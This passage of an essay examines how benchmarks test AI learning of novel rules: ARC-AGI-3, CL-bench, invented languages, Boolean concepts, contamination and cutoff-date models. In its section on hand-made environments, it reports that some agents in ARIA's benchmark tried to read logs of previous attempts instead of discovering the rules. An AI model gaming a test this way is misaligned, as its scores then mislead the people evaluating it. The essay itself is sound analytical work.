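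The yearly contest provides better evidence about harnesses because it uses the private games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. One of the team's earlier entries, The Duck, won a milestone prize using an open model with 27 billion weights that ran locally and could write code. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images rather than to hand-built tools.

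### A fair comparison or forced forgetting

The foundation's original policy excluded special harnesses from its official leaderboard. It argued that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for the task, just as a person can walk into the testing center and start playing without any. A harness can contain a lot of its designers' thinking about the games, much as Evans's analogy program contained his.

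*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from an experiment that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The evidence is more mixed than the paper's conclusion, since neither game was among those three.

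OpenAI's objection was about memory, not special strategies. The standard harness discarded its models' private reasoning after each move, although OpenAI trains them to keep that reasoning over a long task and its products work that way. People in the study could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A low score could therefore reflect poor note-taking by a model that had understood the game.

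Some also doubted that the common interface was fair to all providers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed but general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers report the settings and costs. Since September, the foundation has published both kinds of score.

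The adapter is the better test for comparing AI with people. It contains nothing specific to the games, and it removes a handicap that no human player had. The standard harness is still useful for testing whether a model can identify and write down what it will need later. It also separates the leading models better, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon about 20 points apart, compared with 2.5 points when they use their own settings. Models can evidently score well despite the handicap, since the best standard score rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months.

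### What a perfect score establishes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores can't rise any further. That is accurate for the semi-private games with the adapter. ARC Prize accepts that Astra met the test's main demand, which was to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach a goal in it without specific instructions. Astra completed these hidden games with less experience than typical successful players needed, and so did better than people by ARC Prize's own measure of learning efficiency.

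The foundation said at launch, and repeated after Astra's result, that saturation would not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have a narrow format with fixed rules and goals. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the evidence that a model had built symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, but argued that nobody knows how robust this ability is, which he considers the key question.

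The scores also do not show how the models became so good between May and September. *ARC-AGI-3* counts training on large numbers of similar games as overfitting, because it can raise the score without improving performance on anything else. The foundation cannot rule this out, because it cannot inspect how a commercial model was trained. If developers did train on such games, Astra's result would show that it can quickly learn a new game of a familiar kind, much as the best contest entries can with grid puzzles.

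Finally, every rule in these games already exists in the designers' code, and the player only has to discover it. The foundation plans to test the invention of new ideas in its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4.

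## Teaching a model new rules, languages and concepts in its prompt

A player of the ARC games must discover the rules by acting. In other tests, the prompt contains the new rules, as text or worked examples, followed by questions that depend on them. These tests measure what researchers call context learning.

Such tests can require a model to infer a new rule, follow a stated one, or combine several. In the ◇ problem, a model that sees only the three worked cases has to infer the rule. If the prompt says "reverse the second string, then add the first", the model only has to follow it. To test whether the model can combine rules, the prompt could also explain that ○ deletes the first letter of the string before it, and that the solver must apply ○ before ◇. Then AB ◇ CD○ equals DAB, because CD○ is D. A model that performs both operations correctly but in the wrong order will answer CAB.

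### What CL-bench contains

The most extensive test of context learning is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University published in February. It has 500 contexts, such as manuals, legal codes and sets of experimental data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. In about half the tasks, the model also needs the solution to an earlier task on the same context. The average input is about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. Experts spent about 20 hours writing each context with its tasks and criteria. A second language model grades each answer against yes-or-no criteria, of which there are 31,607 across all the tasks.

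The experts used three methods to make the material new. They invented some of it, including a legal system with precedents for a fictional country and a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, such as a historical event or a scientific definition, so that a model relying on memory gets the answer wrong. They also collected specialized or very recent texts, such as manuals for newly released products. These texts are the least certain to be new to a model, because it may have seen the obscure ones in training, and later models will probably have seen the recent ones.

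As a check, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them (cited in *ContextGuard*, 2026). The answers clearly depend on the contexts. This is weaker evidence that the material is new, because many criteria concern labels, formats and procedures that a context prescribes, and even a model that knew the subject well could not guess those.

The table shows the four categories and the scores of GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested at release.

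| Category | Contexts | Tasks | Example of a task | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 190 | 663 | Decide a case under an invented legal system | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | 140 | 566 | Analyze a position in a new game | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | 100 | 471 | Fix a fault using a product manual | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 70 | 199 | Find a law in experimental data | 18.1% |

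Overall, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. More reasoning helped only a little, since GPT-5.1 still scored 21.2% on its low reasoning setting. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, but two other models agreed with more than 90% of its judgments, as did human annotators who checked 100 answers.

### A drone delivery

One context documents the software of a drone delivery service, with separate modules for navigation, payload and safety. The model has to turn an operator's requests into code, using only functions in the documentation. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that follows the rules.

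The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. He tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called force_launch_override(), which does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function because it was not in the documentation. But its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, so the task counted as failed.

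The model only had to check one name against the documentation to catch the false function, but writing a legal flight plan meant combining rules from several modules with the details of the request, which is the third demand. Dou and colleagues found this pattern in other failures. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 61.5% misapplied something in the context, 55.3% ignored something in it, and 35.3% broke a formatting rule, with many answers doing more than one of these.

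### Near misses and the current score

A solving rate of 23.7% understates how much the model learned from its contexts, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most failures were partial. In their runs, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks.

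The average task has about 17 criteria. If a model had an independent 76% chance of meeting each one, it would solve about 1% of tasks, and it would need a 96% chance per criterion to solve half. Real failures are not independent, which is why GPT-5.1 did much better than 1%. Still, a model that misses a small share of the criteria fails a large share of the tasks, because it must meet every criterion to solve a task.

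Zhong and colleagues then sorted the criteria by what they tested. Only 22.6% clearly concerned the content of the answer, while 55.4% concerned local requirements, such as a prescribed label, a compulsory check or the order of the steps. One context about event logs, for example, requires the exact flag Sequence_Gap_Warning whenever a reserved event number is missing. A model that finds the gap but describes it in its own words fails. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, which was a local requirement in about three-quarters of them. Of these requirements, 95.5% could be traced to the material the model received, so they were not hidden preferences of the graders. But fewer than a quarter could be inferred from the question alone, so a model that searched the context only for an answer to the question would miss most of them.

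Twelve existing methods for searching the context or checking the answer improved GPT-5.1's score by less than one point over giving it the full text. It did better with a simpler procedure, in which the model first listed the requirements it found in the context, then wrote an answer, checked it against the list and repaired it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. Shuffling the lists between tasks lowered the score to below its starting point, and using the same amount of computing for general self-criticism brought no gain, so the content of the lists must have mattered.

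Even so, the model failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Its lists covered 94.4% of the local requirements in the criteria, so it could evidently find them when asked, but it often could not meet them all in one answer.

Zhong and colleagues described 28.14% as the state of the art in July 2026. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page follows the benchmark's public leaderboard, which ranks models by the same all-or-nothing solving rate. The July score came from GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, so it is a poor guide to what December's leading models can do. But newer models do not always do better on CL-bench. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, 5.6 points below its predecessor.

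The same groups also released a companion test with messier material. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, its 405 tasks are based on everyday conversations, scattered notes and records of people's activities. In one, the model has to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. *CL-bench Life* (2026) reports that models again score near zero without the context. But the new material in these tasks is mostly facts about particular people. A bank statement contains no new concepts, so the companion test is a better test of sorting through evidence than of learning rules.

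### Inferring a rule and applying one

Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring a rule is harder for models than applying one. Their evidence comes from the fourth category, in which models have to find patterns themselves. The average score there was 11.8%, about six points below the other three categories, which mostly supply the rules.

The breakdown by subcategory does not support this conclusion well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the experimental data tasks, which come closest to inferring a law from cases. That is higher than its overall score. Observational data and simulated environments lowered the category's average. The category also has the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, and every model did worse as inputs grew. Most models scored below 15% on mathematical formalism, where the context states all the rules.

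How a model has to use a rule may matter more than whether it has to infer the rule. Two of the subcategories are about law. In one, the model looks up provisions and applies them; in the other, it weighs evidence and gives a professional judgment. Every model did better on the first, Qwen 3 Max by more than 25 percentage points. A cleaner comparison of inference and application would use the same rule twice, stating it in one prompt and giving only examples of it in the other.

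KOR-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, mainly tests how well a model applies stated rules. KOR stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning", meaning that knowledge of a subject should be of little help. Each question comes with a new rule from one of five groups: operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual settings, where the stated facts contradict the real world. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 72.88% and GPT-4o 58.00%.

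These scores are far above any on CL-bench, although the models are older. The rules in KOR-Bench are short, and a question usually has one answer to check, so there is less to overlook. A model that can apply a new cipher correctly may still overlook parts of a new legal code. Prior knowledge also has some influence, since practice with other ciphers probably helps with a new one.

### Invented and little-known languages

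A new language is a natural test of all three demands, because its vocabulary, word order and grammar have to work together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tests whether models can follow the rules of an invented language that is described to them in English, with no example sentences. The rules contradict common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that just continues with likely words will break them.

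It targets claims that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. One family of tasks tests whether a model uses a feature because the instructions require it or repeats something because the prompt mentions it. Another tells the model to ignore similarity of meaning. A third asks for translations that keep the relations between words while completely changing their form. The researchers collected 50 answers to each rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without extended reasoning. They also varied the wording of most prompts so that results would not depend on one phrasing.

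At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that models can never do this, but it doesn't show that they do it reliably. Much of the evidence comes from measuring whether answers shift in the direction a rule predicts, and a model that had grasped only part of the rule could produce such a shift.

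Researchers can test models on a real language with few speakers instead of inventing one. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, then scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

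The result seemed to show that a model could learn a grammar by reading about it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues later separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. The translation test is therefore a weak measure of how well a model follows stated rules. A model can raise its score by finding similar sentences and reusing their parts, and the letter-matching score gives partial credit for this.

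Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are contests for school students, require inference more directly. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out enough of the grammar to translate new sentences. The languages are real, so a model may already know something about them, which makes the puzzles a weaker test for AI.

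LINGOLY-TOO, a 2025 benchmark by Khouja and colleagues, disguises the spelling to reduce this advantage. In Indonesian, for example, *rumah* means "house" and *rumah-rumah* means "houses". Swapping letters consistently could turn these into *tulak* and *tulak-tulak*. A model can still work out that repeating a word makes it plural, but it can no longer recognize the word. Models did worse on the disguised puzzles, and their answers varied from one disguise to another. Part of their original success therefore seems to have come from knowing the languages, though unusual spelling may also make the text harder for a model to process.

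### Concepts with short and long formulas

None of these tests has a natural unit of difficulty. Boolean concepts, which combine true-or-false conditions with words like "and" and "or", can be measured by the length of their shortest logical formula. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman showed that people find these concepts harder to learn as that length increases. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tests whether the same is true of language models learning from a prompt.

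Each experiment gave the invented word "bnik" a different meaning. Suppose Alice does not have bnik of the apples when she has 3 out of 10, but does when she has 10 out of 15. "Bnik" could then mean either "more than five" or "more than half". If she had 10 out of 20, she would have bnik of them under the first meaning but not the second. Two cases are not enough to show which meaning is right, so the real prompts gave 20, half of them positive.

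The measure of complexity is the number of operators in the shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one, since the formula is x < 5. "Between 5 and 10" has three, because it needs two comparisons and an "and":

(x > 5) and (10 > x)

The researchers removed concepts that gave nearly the same answers as a simpler one. Otherwise, a model that had learned "more than 5" would look as if it had learned "more than 5 but not 7", since the two differ only when Alice has exactly seven apples.

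The experiment used 18 concepts at each level of complexity from one to five. As complexity rose from one to five, the average accuracy of Qwen2-72B fell from 90% to 74%, and that of the smaller Gemma 2-9B from 83% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so Gemma's advantage over guessing fell by about half. Two other models showed the same trend. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy were strong, from −0.85 to −0.96, but each used only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance.

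Wang and colleagues call this a bias toward simplicity like the one people have. The results show that models learn simple concepts more accurately, which is slightly different from preferring the simpler of two concepts that fit the same examples. Identifying a long formula may also take more than 20 examples. To test for a preference, a researcher could give the model an ambiguous prompt like the one about Alice and see which meaning it chooses.

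Formula length is a useful scale of difficulty because a tester can calculate it before anyone takes the test, then report the length at which a model starts to fail instead of a single percentage. Hernández-Orallo graded his letter sequences in a similar way. Like algorithmic complexity, formula length depends on the language used. If "between" were a basic operator, "between 5 and 10" would have a complexity of one instead of three. Wang and colleagues also allowed only certain fractions, so some concepts may have needed longer formulas than they would in a richer language. A current reasoning model could write out candidate formulas and check them against the examples, so it would probably find all five levels easy. Testers would then need much longer formulas to distinguish the best models.

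Testers could also score learners by how many examples they need, but the score is misleading unless the testers know what each learner started with. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) compares infants in earlier experiments with a small language model that learns by changing its weights. Infants aged 14 months can learn a rule about word order from eight sentences, each repeated four times. The small model, trained from scratch on a similar rule, had learned nothing after ten passes through 1,000 sentences and began to learn with 2,000.

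The infants had been hearing language for more than a year, while the model began with random weights. A large model that learns such a rule from its prompt has an advantage over the infants, because it was trained on more text than any person could read.

The infant experiments also tested something that many prompt tests leave out: learning a rule despite exceptions. Infants who heard 16 training sentences learned the rule when five of those sentences broke it, but not when six did. Examples of "bnik" contain no mistakes, so one counterexample is enough to reject a hypothesis, whereas people learning a real language cannot reject a rule so quickly.

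### Recombination, careful reading and unseen cases

Critics can object that all these tasks recombine ideas the model already has. The meanings of "bnik" consist of comparisons, and even an invented legal system has courts and precedents. Dou and colleagues largely accept this. They say that a model doing context learning applies its own reasoning abilities to new knowledge.

The objection is correct, but people also learn new concepts through old ones, and a new combination of old concepts can have consequences that none of them has alone. These tests cannot show that a model has formed a concept it could not have built from those it already had. They also cannot establish exactly which concepts it already had, though researchers can study that more directly by removing a concept from the training data.

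A more damaging objection to CL-bench is that it rewards careful reading rather than learning. Zhong and colleagues' analysis supports this objection, since most of the criteria test local requirements. A model that copies the flag Sequence_Gap_Warning into its answer has followed an instruction but may have learned nothing that would help it with another case.

The usual reply is that a good test asks about cases the text does not discuss. If a fictional legal code sets a fine for fishing without a permit, a model can simply look up the amount. But if the dispute is about a permit that expired while the boat was at sea, no sentence in the code states the verdict, and the model may have to combine provisions on permits, emergencies and intent. Questions that require applying a rule in reverse also can't be answered by lookup alone.

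This reply holds for some CL-bench tasks better than for others. The model had to construct the drone's flight plan, which was not in the documentation, but one of the pieces it left out was the drone's number, which was in the request. The solving rate does not distinguish between failing to derive a conclusion and failing to notice a requirement. Scoring the two separately would show more clearly what the model had learned.

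When the new structure is a long set of interacting rules, however, noticing all of them is part of learning it. A judge who overlooks an exception on page 40 of a statute can reach the wrong verdict however well he reasons about the rest.

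## How a test keeps its tasks new

A task may be new to a model but familiar to its developers, or new in its details but familiar in its form. Anyone who claims a test measures new learning therefore has to say who had not seen the tasks and how much of each task was new.

### New items, new rules and new kinds of task

A model that has learned the ◇ rule from worked cases may never have seen the problem QR ◇ ST, whose answer is TSQR, but only the item is new, because the rule is the same. If three worked cases introduce a different operation, ☆, that deletes the vowels and doubles what is left, the rule is new but the format is familiar. The model can still assume that there is one rule to find, that all the cases follow it and that a question comes at the end. A game in which letters move around a screen without explanation would be a new kind of task, because the model could assume none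 of these things.

A model that solves new items shows that it can apply a rule. If the rules are also new, solving the items shows that it can learn within a family of problems. Testing whether it can learn without having practiced on that family requires a new kind of task.

The hidden ARC puzzles use new rules in a format developers have known since 2019. ARC-AGI-3 was close to a new kind of task when it launched in March 2026, but by September developers had had its 25 public games for about six months. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore measures something somewhat different from the scores at launch.

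### New to the developer as well

Chollet uses the term developer-aware generalization for success in situations that neither a system nor its developer has encountered before. ANALOGY did not show this kind of generalization, because its developer, Evans, already knew how such analogies worked.

AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI*, a write-up of a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, applies the same demand to video games. Researchers had built systems that mastered a suite of Atari games, but the researchers knew the games during development and could have built useful strategies into the systems. Kamradt proposed the harder goal of beating 100 games that neither the system nor its developer had seen. He also doubted that playing Pokémon shows much about learning. Google's Gemini had reportedly finished the game, but the models had read a great deal about Pokémon in training, so an observer cannot tell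 learning from recall. Even with that knowledge, Claude once stayed stuck in the same city for three days.

Chollet's demand is harder to apply to a language model than to a program written by one person, like Evans's. The staff and contractors who write practice tasks contribute to the model, as does anyone whose text ends up in the training data. Taken strictly, the demand requires that none of them has seen the test tasks or written anything very similar.

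### Hidden tasks

Keeping the tasks secret helps, but they can still leak while people or models are taking the test. Kamradt says the ARC Prize Foundation rented computers and tested its human volunteers in person partly to protect the data. The private set is the safest because the programs tested on it run offline and cannot send the tasks anywhere. The semi-private tasks go to the companies behind commercial models, and Chollet and colleagues accept that this carries some risk of leakage. The best-known ARC scores, those of the leading commercial models, therefore come from the less secure set.

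Scores also give teams some information about hidden tasks. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten each. A team that tries ten versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest leaderboard score has partly fitted it to the leaderboard's tasks without seeing them. The team gains little from this, because the final ranking depends on a separate set of private tasks.

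### Overfitting without leaked answers

A hidden set can remain secret and still lose some of its novelty. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the prompt presented the grids as lists of digits and did not mention ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colors for 3 and 6. Even someone who knew that each digit stood for a different one of ARC's ten colors would have only a one in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

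ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online for years. Knowing that the digit 3 stands for green does not solve a puzzle, but the finding shows that the model can recognize the test from its format and may then draw on what it has learned from other ARC puzzles.

Hidden tasks expose ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Chollet and colleagues describe a different problem, knowledge-dependent overfitting, which can raise scores on hidden tasks too. Suppose designers write 1,000 string puzzles, publish 900 and hide 100. Every rule applies two operations in order, chosen from a stock of 20, such as reversing, swapping and doubling. A model that trains on the published puzzles can learn all 20 operations. It then has only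 400 possible rules to consider for each hidden puzzle, and three worked cases will often rule out all but one. Someone new to these puzzles would first have to think of the operations, so the trained model has much less left to learn, even though no answers have leaked.

This can happen when the public and hidden tasks are very similar and the model has trained on a lot of public material. The similarity is partly deliberate. ARC's designers intended the public training tasks to show solvers all the core knowledge they would need, and developers need realistic examples to check that their software works. Making a public set more useful for these purposes also makes it better practice for the hidden one.

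Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether developers did this on purpose or by accident, or how much it raised the scores. They still think reasoning models have made real progress, because the models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they know. In Chollet's formula, the practice adds to a model's priors, so the same score represents less efficient learning.

### Fresh, generated and hand-made tasks

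Designers can also write new tasks after a model's training has ended, though later models can train on those tasks once they are public. A new task may still use an old rule. For example, no model has seen the sudoku in tomorrow's newspaper, but its rules will be the same as those of earlier sudokus. Chollet and colleagues treat replacing tests as a permanent part of the work. Designers study what AI systems have learned to do, then build a test of something else.

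A program can generate far more tasks than people can write, but it builds them from a fixed set of parts, like the 20 string operations, which a model can learn with enough practice. Keeping the generator secret helps only if its tasks don't resemble ones that developers can generate themselves.

Hand-made environments are more varied but also more expensive, and their rules can leak during the test. The British government research agency ARIA (2026) puts AI agents into simulated worlds whose hidden rules they must discover by experiment. In one of its benchmarks, each model gets three runs in each world and the best one counts. In early runs, some agents could see old logs or shared folders. Instead of rediscovering the rules, they sometimes tried to read about previous attempts, which would mean the world was no longer new to them.

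Some test designers also invent the laws of nature. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) separately evaluates four steps of a physicist's work, which are finding a regularity, stating it so that others can use it, predicting from it and reviewing the result. An invented law cannot be in the training data, but it may resemble one that is. If gravity in the invented world weakens with the cube of distance, a model that knows Newton's inverse-square law may only have to change the exponent from 2 to 3.

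### Searching the training text

Another way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test tasks. A search for "AB ◇ CD = DCAB" would find an exact copy, but it would miss "XY # PQ = QPXY", which follows the same rule with different letters and a different sign. It can also miss translations of the task, pictures of it and explanations in other words. Outsiders cannot search a commercial model's training data.

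Even developers with full access to a model's training data can struggle to establish what it contains. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese whose training text is meant to end in 1840. No file in the collection has the title of either historical work used to test the model. This rules out a complete copy under its own title, but another book in the collection could still quote either work at length. The alternative is to test what the model knows. Gemini revealed such knowledge by accident when it named the colors in its reasoning.

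### Removing one concept

Researchers could remove an important concept from the training data and then try to teach it to the finished model. This method is stronger than looking for a task that the model has not seen.

The proposal comes from the discussion under a forum post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*. A reader asked whether its author would be surprised by a language model that learned new concepts from a few examples and then reasoned with them. The author replied that it depended on the concept. Given one list of things that are red and smaller than a microwave and another of everything else, a model could probably learn the difference, then sort new items or infer that something on the first list must be red. The author would find this impressive, "but not that impressive".

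The author contrasted "red and smaller than a microwave" with angular momentum, which they called a "new thing under the sun". Developers would train a model on text that covers momentum and rotation but never mentions angular momentum or its mathematics. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum.

Anyone who understands "red" and "smaller than a microwave" already knows everything that follows from combining them, but someone could understand both momentum and rotation without suspecting that angular momentum exists. Suppose a 2-kilogram ball on a string circles at 3 meters per second, 1 meter from the center, and someone pulls the string in to half a meter. The ball speeds up to 6 meters per second. Its momentum, mass times speed, rises from 6 to 12, and its energy of motion rises from 9 joules to 36. But its angular momentum,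 distance times momentum, stays at 6. Angular momentum also explains why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms and why a planet speeds up as it approaches the sun.

Another participant doubted that angular momentum would be so hard. If a reasoning model saw several different problems to which the concept applied, it might notice that the same product recurred. With further sets of problems, it could learn to add up the product over many objects and eventually answer questions about angular momentum correctly. Recent models' performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games makes this more plausible, since they can find rules that nobody has told them. But those models may have been trained on ideas much like the games' rules, and the experiment is supposed to exclude such training.

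The author later called the angular momentum example "very underspecified/confused". The modern formula for angular momentum uses the cross product, a way of multiplying two quantities that have directions. If developers leave the cross product in the training data, the model already has a tool for working out angular momentum. If they remove it, the model lacks something that physicists did not need, since they had worked out angular momentum in detail before anyone stated the cross product explicitly. The author now thinks that most concepts are spread across intellectual history in this way, so developers cannot cleanly separate them from the rest of the training data.

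A simple word filter would not be enough. Kepler's second law says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is the conservation of angular momentum in geometric form. The law predates the modern term, so a filter for "angular momentum" would leave many statements of the concept in place. A thorough filter would have to remove text about gyroscopes, torque and much of quantum physics, and the resulting model might fail only because it knew too little physics. The author expected the experiment to be very expensive in any case.

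Easier versions of the test use concepts the model has already learned and try to hide them. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. A model that solves one may have worked it out or recognized a familiar idea in plain words. Telling a modern model to act as if it had no knowledge from after a certain date is no more reliable. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it is linked to the question only causally.

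### Models with a cutoff date

Researchers can remove everything written after a certain date, so they don't have to decide which texts involve a concept. The cutoff removes the concept and everything people later built on it.

The best-documented example is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

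Levine and colleagues then tested whether talkie could learn to program. Nobody in 1930 had a digital computer, so the programming language Python should have been new to it. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

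Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, because the change is what reverses the code. But a model could also make a one-character change like this by luck in 100 attempts. The result would be stronger if the model also wrote decoders for several other codes, particularly ones that need more than a change of sign.

The main danger for such models is text from after the cutoff. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), such text can get in when a 1925 book has a new preface from 1960, a library catalog gives the wrong date, or an editor has added footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases. An earlier version of talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-weight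 version could also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

These leaks matter for some of the tests that Levine and colleagues suggest, which would check whether a model can arrive at later inventions, such as a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a 1942 patent for photocopying. Much of the leaked material dates from the same period, so if talkie described a photocopier, it might have read about one.

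### How to check for leaks

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its model, TypewriterLM, with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the training data's cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the data. A wrong answer is little evidence of clean data unless the model can also answer questions about events before the cutoff, because a model that retains few facts would fail on later events even if it had been trained on modern text. Correct answers about earlier events do not prove that the data is clean either, since the model may have learned about those events from a modern history book.

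A second check measures how well a model predicts descriptions of events. If its training text really ends in 1930, it should predict descriptions of later events less well. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from The New York Times and found that its predictions got worse after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The slower decline for the 1930s and 1940s could be due to the leaked text, or to those decades still resembling the period the training text covers.

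*Lüshi-1840* shows how misleading this check can be. It compares a model's difficulty with the record of the years after 1840 to its difficulty with the years up to 1820. For four general-purpose models without a cutoff, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01, so the two periods were about equally hard. A working cutoff should raise the ratio, but the ratio was higher for models of older text whether or not their training text ended in 1840. It was 1.09 even for a small model whose training collection contained the test work. The check measures how much text about a given period a model was trained on, so a higher ratio does not prove that the training text contained nothing later than the cutoff.

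### The general relativity test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test for a model with a cutoff date. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily). In his view, a system that succeeded would have artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which an AI system tries to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

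A model trained only on text up to 1911 would have a considerable head start on general relativity. Einstein had published his special theory of relativity in 1905. In 1907 he had the idea that became the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The model would still have to produce the idea that gravity could be a curvature of space and time, and find the equations for it.

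*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarizes a report in Nature, describes an attempt with an earlier cutoff by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it observations that physicists could already make by then, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation, but it did not develop the idea. Most of its attempts failed, and much of the time it imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

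One good sentence among many failures is weak evidence of discovery, especially when the reader knows which sentence to look for. Newton had also thought of light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the model's training data may have contained a similar idea.

The failures are hard to interpret too, because models trained on old text are weak. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, notes that there is still too little usable historical text to build very large models. Much of what exists is in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training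 text is meant to exclude.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022 but far less capable than the models of late 2026. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 one, and a collection limited to English would lack much of the relevant physics, because Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German.

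In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models would fail for a deeper reason. He says that Einstein had too few observations to find his theory by generalizing from data and had to leap to new assumptions, which Zahavy thinks these models are structurally unable to do. The failure of Machina Mirabilis does not support him, because a model that barely understands physics would fail whether or not it could make such leaps. Zahavy grants that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them. A useful control might be to give a historical model those assumptions and see whether it can derive anything from them. If it cannot, we can learn very little from its failure to find them.

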